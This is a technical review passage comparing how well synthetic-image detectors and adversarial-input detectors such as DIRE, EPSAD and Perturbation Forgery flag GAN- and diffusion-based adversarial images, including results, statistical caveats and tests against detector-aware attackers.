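The team scored each detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher, meaning more suspicious, score than a random natural image. Suppose three natural images score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three attacked images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The attacked image has the higher score in three of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

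| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.396 | 0.526 |
| LGrad | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Universal-Detector | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| DIRE | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.914 |

CNN-Detection's AUROC of 0.396 on DiffAttack means that it usually rated an untouched photograph as more likely to be synthetic than an attacked one. This is unlikely to be chance. If the detector scored images at random, its AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m and n are the numbers of natural and attacked images. With only 100 of each, the standard deviation is 0.04, so 0.396 would be about two and a half standard deviations below 0.5.

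CNN-Detection's AUROC on DiffAttack may be below 0.5 because the attack tends to smooth textures, as the SCOOTER study found, and so removes some of the fine detail that the detector links to GANs. Reversing the detector's outputs would raise its AUROC on DiffAttack to 0.604 but lower it on CDA from 0.705 to 0.295, so a defender would have to know which attack to expect.

Universal-Detector has the highest score of the four on DiffAttack but is close to guessing on Diff-PGD, so results on one diffusion attack don't necessarily carry over to another. If Wang, Li and colleagues used the Diff-PGD output that stays within a fixed pixel limit, the images were nearly identical to the photographs, and CLIP's features may hardly have changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Universal-Detector did much better on the GAN-based attacks, which probably had the same limit.

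DIRE is the only one of the four detectors with an AUROC of about 0.9 on every attack. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error remains informative even when the image started as a photograph. This is plausible for DiffAttack, whose images come out of a diffusion model, but less so for CDA, TTP and M3D, which don't use one. DIRE was designed to treat low reconstruction error as the sign of a generated image, and adding a GAN's noise to a photograph should, if anything, raise that error.

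File formats could explain part of DIRE's consistency. ImageNet photographs are JPEGs, and researchers often save attacked images as PNGs to preserve small changes. The paper's main text doesn't state which formats the team used. Given what Ricker and colleagues found, DIRE needs to be retested with every image in the same format before anyone relies on its scores.

### Why an edited photograph may carry weaker traces

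Every pixel in a synthesised image comes from the generator, but an edited photograph may keep many of its original pixels, along with the camera's sensor noise and compression marks. How much survives depends on the edit. DiffAttack passes the whole picture through a diffusion model, so traces of the generator could appear throughout the image. An attack that changes one region and pastes it back into the photograph leaves traces only in that region.

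Ricker and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs in which Stable Diffusion had redrawn a rectangle. In AEROBLADE's map, the reconstruction error was clearly lower inside the rectangle than around it. But averaging over the whole picture weakens this signal, as it does with quality scores. Suppose the average error is 10 units for photographs and 4 for generated images. If the redrawn region covers a tenth of a photograph, the photograph's average error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is close to the usual 10.

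Detectors also miss some local edits in practice. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated as evidence about public events and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Its comparisons of edited images with their originals include local edits that most detectors missed, even though they had correctly classified the originals as real. For 37% of the generated or edited images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

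Neither the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues nor the other detector studies described here tested fully synthesised adversarial images, such as those from AdvDiff or NatADiff, though such a test may exist. These images probably carry roughly the same traces as harmless output from the same generator. VENOM, for example, uses Stable Diffusion, and AEROBLADE detects ordinary Stable Diffusion images very well. But steering the generator towards a wrong label might weaken or strengthen the traces, and finding out would require a direct comparison of steered and unsteered images.

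### Performance on ordinary generated images

The best available guide to synthesised attacks is therefore how detectors do on ordinary generated images, and recent results are poor for detectors used as released. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering*, compared their own method with ten others on four collections. The accuracies of the detectors discussed here were:

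| Detector | Synthbuster | GenImage | AIGCDetect | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGrad | 44.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| DIRE | 47.6% | 61.9% | 53.7% | 46.7% |
| UnivFD | 61.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 57.3% |
| AEROBLADE | 63.6% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 47.7% |

Accuracy depends on the threshold a detector uses to separate real from generated images, so these figures aren't directly comparable with AUROC. On GenImage, UnivFD has an accuracy of only 69.2% but an average precision of 0.91, so it ranks the images well but its threshold is in the wrong place.

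A better threshold wouldn't make most detectors reliable on newer images. *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of 26 modern generators, tested 15 detectors as released. Most had an accuracy near 50%, and none had an average precision, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, above 0.592. Three detectors flagged at most 0.2% of the generated images.

Retraining detectors helps a great deal. The detector MAFDNet, trained on the AIGI-26 collection, reached an average precision between 0.835 and 0.999, depending on the generator. But the gains don't always carry over to other images. After the same training, UnivFD flagged 91.6% of the generated images in a different collection, DailyBench, but also 85.8% of the real ones. CNN-Detection flagged 83.5% of the generated images and 51.2% of the real ones.

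Ordinary image processing also lowers detectors' scores. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) blurred, shrank and heavily compressed images and added noise, without attacking the detectors. The average AUROC of four detectors fell from 0.875 to 0.666. For this reason, the contest described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) included 36 kinds of processing as well as images from 42 generators.

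All these figures come from images that were not tailored to the detector. Mavali and colleagues found that trained detectors, including a commercial one, can themselves be fooled. Two 2026 papers, *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues) and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer), found the same for detectors based on reconstruction error, including DIRE and AEROBLADE. A detector that scores well against an attack on the classifier alone may therefore fail when the attacker also targets the detector.

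### Does greater realism make an image harder to detect?

If detectors responded to the same flaws as people, the most convincing images would also be the hardest to flag. *DRAGON* (Bertazzini, Shullani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 diffusion models. One set of images used only ImageNet class names as prompts. For the other, a language model expanded each name into a detailed description of a photograph. The expanded prompts raised each generator's average MPS, a score from a network trained on human preferences, from 4–7 to 12–15.

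The table shows how often four pretrained detectors were right, with real and generated images counting equally. DE-FAKE and CLIPDet both use CLIP features. The team also tested the generated images as JPEGs compressed about as much as ImageNet's photographs, because file formats might affect the results.

| Generated images | DE-FAKE | DIRE | CLIPDet | UnivFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, PNG | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
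| Detailed prompts, PNG | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Short prompts, JPEG | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Detailed prompts, JPEG | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Only DIRE lost more than two points on the more realistic images, and that loss disappeared once all the files were JPEGs. Compression alone lowered its score by 16 points on the images from short prompts, which is further evidence that DIRE partly detects file formats. Retraining on DRAGON had a much larger effect than realism, raising UnivFD from 0.61 to 0.81 and DE-FAKE from 0.87 to 0.99.

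The increase in realism is less certain than the MPS scores suggest. Two other preference scores barely changed, and no people rated the images. MPS also measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the prompts had changed. Bertazzini and colleagues acknowledge that many of the improved images still look unrealistic, particularly those with human figures.

*REALIS* (2026) gives some reason to expect a larger effect. Its detectors had an average AUROC of 0.867 on the validation images but only about 0.75 on a set called "Expert". Both comparisons used the same real photographs, so the drop must come from the generated images, which may have differed in more than realism. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that all the detectors it tested did much worse on Chameleon, often close to guessing. Chameleon consists of generated images that had passed as real with human viewers, but it also includes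 processed images from unknown generators, and either the processing or the generators could lower the scores.

Human ratings are a poor predictor of whether software will flag an attack's images. For example, AdvPP's success with SCOOTER's raters gives little reason to think that its images would evade a detector trained on images from similar generators.

### "Generated" does not mean "adversarial"

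Synthetic-image detectors are also meant to flag harmless generated pictures, such as an advertisement or a birthday card, so a flag can't show that an image would fool a classifier. Researchers would need to compare attacked images with harmless ones from the same generator to find out whether a detector responds to the attack itself. Wang, Li and colleagues compared attacked images only with natural photographs.

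Attacks are also likely to be rare, which makes most flags false alarms even when a detector seems accurate. Suppose a website receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of other images. It will flag 80 attacks and 4,995 other images, so only 1.6% of the flagged images will be attacks. For half the flagged images to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%.

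Those assumptions are generous compared with the results for attacked photographs. If the scores of both kinds of image follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to catch 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate. With its AUROC of about 0.91, DIRE would catch roughly 60%.

Harmless generated images make the problem worse. Suppose that they make up a tenth of the 99,900 other images and that the detector correctly flags 80% of them as generated. It then flags 7,992 harmless generated images, about 4,496 photographs and 80 attacks, so only 0.6% of its flags are attacks. A detector that recognised more generated images would flag even more harmless ones. This matters less to a service that accepts only camera photographs, for instance for identity documents, because it would want to reject harmless generated images anyway.

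## Do detectors of adversarial inputs flag them?

An ideal adversarial-input detector would flag a photograph altered to fool a classifier but pass a harmless image made with Stable Diffusion. Most of these detectors grew out of research on small pixel changes, which they catch very reliably, but they do much worse on generated attacks. In the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, the detector that did best on ordinary pixel noise was no better than guessing on one diffusion attack and far worse than guessing on the other.

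### Neighbours, uncertainty and artificial noise

LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) measures how quickly an image gains neighbours as one looks further out from it in the classifier's feature space. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. The usual estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

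LID = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹

An image with two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1 has an LID of 2.9, while one with neighbours at 0.9 and 1 has an LID of 19. The idea is that natural images lie near a sheet-like region of feature space, and that an attack pushes an image off it, where LID is higher. A simple model trained on natural, noisy and attacked images then uses these values to classify an image as attacked or not.

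LiBRe measures a classifier's uncertainty by turning the classifier into a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. It runs an image through the network several times, drawing new weights each time, and treats the image as suspicious if the answers vary widely. During training, LiBRe adds random noise to images so that the network becomes uncertain about disturbed ones.

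LID and LiBRe both need access to the classifier they protect. On PGD, the standard pixel attack, LID had an AUROC of 0.975 and LiBRe had 0.955 (0.5 is chance). Wang, Li and colleagues give no results for either method on generated attacks.

SPAD detects adversarial faces without using the classifier. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained it on photographs of faces and on copies altered with three kinds of artificial noise. Two kinds imitate pixel attacks, one with noise that varies from point to point and the other with noise in small blocks. The third consists of soft-edged patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth, where the team expected GAN attacks to leave traces.

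SPAD scores each cell of a grid laid over the picture and keeps only the most suspicious result, so it doesn't dilute a small local change the way a detector that averages over the whole picture does. The colour patches depend on knowing where the facial features are, and Wang, Li and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the patches to ImageNet.

### How EPSAD works

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, introduced EPSAD, which measures how far an image departs from what a diffusion model has learned about photographs. It relies on the density gradient, ∇ log p(x). For every pixel, this gives the direction and amount of change that would make the image more probable under the model. EPSAD tests an image in four steps:

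1. Add noise at many levels to the test image and to a set of natural photographs: xₜ = γₜx₀ + σₜz, where z is random noise. On ImageNet, EPSAD uses the first 50 of the model's 1,000 levels, so the noise stays fairly mild.
2. Use a pretrained diffusion model to estimate the density gradient of each noisy copy.
3. Average the gradients over the noise levels to get S(x) = Eₜ ∇ log pₜ(x), which has as many values as the image itself.
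4. Compare the result for the test image y with those for the n natural photographs:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

Here k measures similarity. The first term is the same for every test image, and the last usually is too, so the middle term determines the result. The less the test image's gradients resemble those of natural photographs, the larger the distance and the more suspicious the image.

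Averaging over noise levels matters because the gradient at a single level is unreliable. On the BIM attack, a detector that used only the gradient's size at one noise level had an AUROC of 0.721, while EPSAD reached 1.000.

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with a simplified case. Suppose natural images with added noise follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The density gradient at x is then −(x − μ)/v, which averages zero over natural images. If an attack adds a fixed change ε to each image, the average becomes −ε/v, and a detector can look for that shift.

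EPSAD also benefits from training on real attacks. Its developers trained the similarity function k on 10,000 natural images and 20,000 images attacked with two versions of FGSM, a simple one-step pixel attack, so its training covers some pixel noise even when it doesn't include the particular attack under test.

### Results on generated attacks

The table shows the AUROC of the three adversarial-input detectors that Wang, Li and colleagues tested on generated attacks, with PGD for comparison. The CDA, TTP and M3D attacks use GANs. Perturbation Forgery is the team's own detector.

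| Detector | PGD | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAD | 0.985 | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| EPSAD | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |

EPSAD does well on CDA, whose noise covers the whole image, much like PGD's. It does worse on TTP and M3D, whose noise is more localised, and fails on both diffusion attacks. SPAD scores about 0.1 lower on the diffusion attacks than on PGD but remains useful, even though it was built for faces.

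EPSAD is also slow. It took 397 seconds to check 100 images, while each of the others took about 5 seconds. At that speed, EPSAD would take about 110 hours to check 100,000 images on the same hardware.

### Why one score is far below guessing

EPSAD's AUROC on DiffAttack, 0.470, is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images per attack. If they used as many natural images, random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. EPSAD's AUROC on Diff-PGD, 0.151, is about 27 standard deviations below 0.5. In 85% of pairs, it rated the untouched photograph as more suspicious than the attacked one.

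The team attributes the low AUROC to the uneven noise of generative attacks. That could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one so far below it. A more likely explanation, though an interpretation the experiment did not test, is that a diffusion model had already moved the attacked images closer to what such models score as typical. Real photographs have sensor grain and compression marks that make them slightly unusual, so an image that has lost some of these may get a less suspicious score than the photograph it came from.

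The simplified case shows how this could happen. The gradient −(x − μ)/v shrinks as x moves towards μ. If each image were a single number and an attack halved its distance from μ, a random attacked image would be further from μ than a random natural one in about 29.5% of pairs ((2/π) arctan(0.5)), giving an AUROC of 0.295. With thousands of pixels, a much smaller shift towards μ would have the same effect.

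The settings also fit this explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues ran Diff-PGD with three of 50 denoising steps. If the steps are evenly spaced, these three cover roughly the first 60 of 1,000 noise levels. EPSAD examines the first 50, so the attack's diffusion model had removed almost exactly the kind of noise that EPSAD measures.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation, though. First, it works best for Diff-PGD's denoised output, but Diff-PGD produces two outputs and the team doesn't specify which it tested. Second, DiffAttack also passes the whole picture through a diffusion model, yet its AUROC is only slightly below 0.5. Perhaps DiffAttack's other changes raise EPSAD's scores about as much as the smoothing lowers them. Running unattacked photographs through Diff-PGD's diffusion model and checking whether EPSAD's scores still fall would help settle the question.

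If the explanation is right, a defender could flag images with unusually low scores as well as those with unusually high ones. This might catch Diff-PGD, but it would probably also flag harmless photographs that a phone had automatically denoised.

### How Perturbation Forgery learns

Perturbation Forgery trains a detector on made-up attacks. Like SPAD, it disturbs natural images with artificial noise, but it bases that noise on a real attack:

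1. Run FGSM on training photographs and subtract the originals, which leaves only the noise. Estimate its mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ from 1,000 examples.
2. For each training batch, shift these values at random: μ̂ᵢ = μ̂ + αᵢmᵢ and Σ̂ᵢ = Σ̂ + βᵢVᵢ, where mᵢ and Vᵢ are random and αᵢ and βᵢ set the size of the shift. Over many batches, this produces a cloud of noise distributions around the original one.
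3. Make a mask for each photograph. Two networks mark the areas that stand out to a viewer or matter most to a classifier, and an edge filter called the Sobel operator keeps only the sharp edges within them.
4. Draw noise from the shifted distribution and add it to half the photographs, but only where the mask allows. Train a classifier to separate these from the untouched half.

The random shifts are supposed to prepare the detector for pixel attacks other than FGSM, and the mask for generative attacks, which tend to concentrate their changes in detailed, prominent parts of a picture.

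The mask's edge filter is essential against some attacks. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.523 on DiffAttack and to 0.555 on Diff-PGD. It also fell to about 0.7 on TTP and M3D, but hardly changed on CDA, whose noise isn't localised. Removing either of the two networks that choose the areas lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02 on any attack, because the areas marked by one network partly make up for the loss of those marked by the other.

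With the full mask, Perturbation Forgery has the highest AUROC on all five generated attacks. Its lead over the best synthetic-image detectors is small: 0.002 over Universal-Detector on DiffAttack and 0.008 over DIRE on Diff-PGD. With 1,000 images of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC this high is about 0.006, so the smallest gap could easily be due to chance. Perturbation Forgery would catch roughly 64% of these attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about 60% for DIRE under the same bell-curve assumption.

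Perturbation Forgery's lead over forgery detectors is clearer on faces. Against two GAN attacks on face recognition, AdvMakeup and AMT-GAN, it scored 0.976 and 0.922, while SPAD scored 0.966 and 0.897. One of the two face-forgery detectors in the comparison scored 0.525 and 0.882, and the other scored 0.618 and 0.651.

### What these results leave open

The team that designed Perturbation Forgery also ran this comparison, and SPAD has the same first author, Qian Wang, so independent tests would be more convincing. The team acknowledges that it had to find good noise settings by repeated experiment, and that two of the mask's thresholds strongly affect detection of M3D and Diff-PGD. If the team chose those thresholds by checking results on the test attacks, the attacks weren't entirely unseen.

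The detector's performance also depends on its training images. A version trained on CIFAR-10's small images scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on pixel attacks against ImageNet photographs. Training on both datasets brought the scores back to at least 0.99.

A deeper limit is that the theory applies only to attacks that change an image by a bounded amount. It describes an attacked image as x̂ = x + η, an original photograph plus noise. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that different attacks must have similar noise because each can move an image by at most ε. If every noise distribution lies within ε of no noise, any two lie within 2ε of each other. DiffAttack has no such bound and can change single pixels by far more than 4/255, the limit for the pixel attacks in this experiment. The theory therefore doesn't predict the good result on DiffAttack, which is an experimental finding.

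A fully synthesised image, such as one from AdvDiff or NatADiff, has no x to subtract and so no η. The detector could still score it, but the detector's training gives little reason to expect it to work unless generated images happen to have edges that look like disturbed ones.

For the same reason, the DiffAttack result may reflect traces of the diffusion model instead of the attack, since the experiment included no harmless pictures edited with the same model.

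### Diffusion inversion and CLIP

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, adapted DIRE to adversarial inputs. Their detector reconstructs an image as DIRE does, but it gives the reconstruction itself, instead of a map of differences, to a classifier trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. It also needs far more computation than DIRE. In a test on very faint PGD noise, it correctly classified 93% of images with the default 1,000 steps but only 53% with 250.

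Lorenz and colleagues tested one generated attack, DiffAttack, and no GAN attacks. Their detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on DiffAttack and classified 99.9% of images correctly. EPSAD had an AUROC of 0.470 on the same attack, although both methods used a diffusion model from the same software library. The main difference is probably training, because Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on thousands of examples of that attack. When they trained one detector on five pixel attacks and tested it on others, they described its ability to transfer to unforeseen attacks as "very low".

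The perfect score may also have a simpler cause, which is black padding in the adversarial images. DiffAttack's images were 224 pixels square and the diffusion model needed 256, so the team added black strips on the left and at the bottom. The central crop used for testing would still contain 16 pixels of each strip. The paper doesn't specify whether the clean images were padded the same way. If they weren't, the detector could have separated the two sets by the black border alone.

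*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) introduced a detector that protects CLIP-style models. It measures how well an image matches 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It then summarises the matches in 43 numbers, including measures of how concentrated the matches are in one category, whether related prompts get similar results, and how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

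The tests didn't include any GAN or diffusion attacks. The closest was Flow, which warps the image instead of adding noise to it. Detectors trained only on PGD had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.97 on Flow, so the method can detect at least one type of attack it wasn't trained on. A diffusion attack that redraws a scene convincingly might still produce the same pattern of matches as an ordinary image, and so go undetected.

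*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another CLIP-based detector, which reached about 99.9% accuracy on faces. The paper mentions diffusion-based perturbations among the unseen attacks that CLIP's features should withstand, but its experiments cover only eight gradient-based attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

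All the AUROC figures for generated attacks come from attackers who did not try to avoid detection. That is a weak test, because a detector is usually a neural network too, and an attacker who has a copy can optimise against it as they would against the classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to a classifier and found it worked surprisingly well, but they also built an attack that fooled both at once. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

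Tramèr (2022) argues more generally in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector could be used to classify attacked images correctly, although the method would be far too slow in practice. Suppose a detector accepted every clean photograph and rejected every misclassified image within a distance ε of one. Given an attacked image within ε/2 of its original, a defender could search everything within ε/2 of the attacked image for an image the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is in range. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly, and the defender can give the attacked image the same label.

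Researchers have found it very hard to build classifiers that resist attacks, so a detector that seems to solve the problem easily deserves suspicion. This argument applies directly only to attacks with a distance bound, but removing the bound gives the attacker more freedom, which can only make the defender's job harder.

Wang, Li and colleagues did test Perturbation Forgery against an informed attacker. Following Carlini and Wagner, they looked for a change η, within the usual bound, that maximises

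L(f(x̂), y) + α L(f_d(x̂), y_d)

The first term rises as the output of the classifier f moves away from the correct label y, and the second rises as the output of the detector f_d moves away from "adversarial". The weight α, set to 1, balances the two terms. Across five pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.902 to 0.918, compared with 0.995 to 0.999 when the attacker ignored the detector.

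The drop to an AUROC of 0.91 is a larger loss than it looks, although the team calls the result robust. Before the drop, the detector caught about 98% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores followed a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean catching only about a third at that rate. A determined attacker would also try other values of α. The team doesn't report how often the combined attack still fooled the classifier, and none of the five attacks used a generative model.

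Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a bigger drop. On CIFAR-10, their detector's AUROC against PGD, Flow and a third attack, CW, fell from at least 0.98 when the attacker ignored the detector to between 0.77 and 0.82 when the attacker took it into account. On a second dataset, STL-10, the AUROC fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.81 and 0.86. The detector still beat four simpler ones under the same conditions, including one that used LID, whose AUROC averaged about 0.65 on each dataset.

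Wang, Li and colleagues list AutoAttack and two other methods as "adaptive attacks", and EPSAD scored at least 0.99 on all three. The test was less demanding than that label suggests, because the attacker could see the classifier but knew nothing about the detector. The scores therefore don't show that EPSAD would detect attacks designed to evade it.
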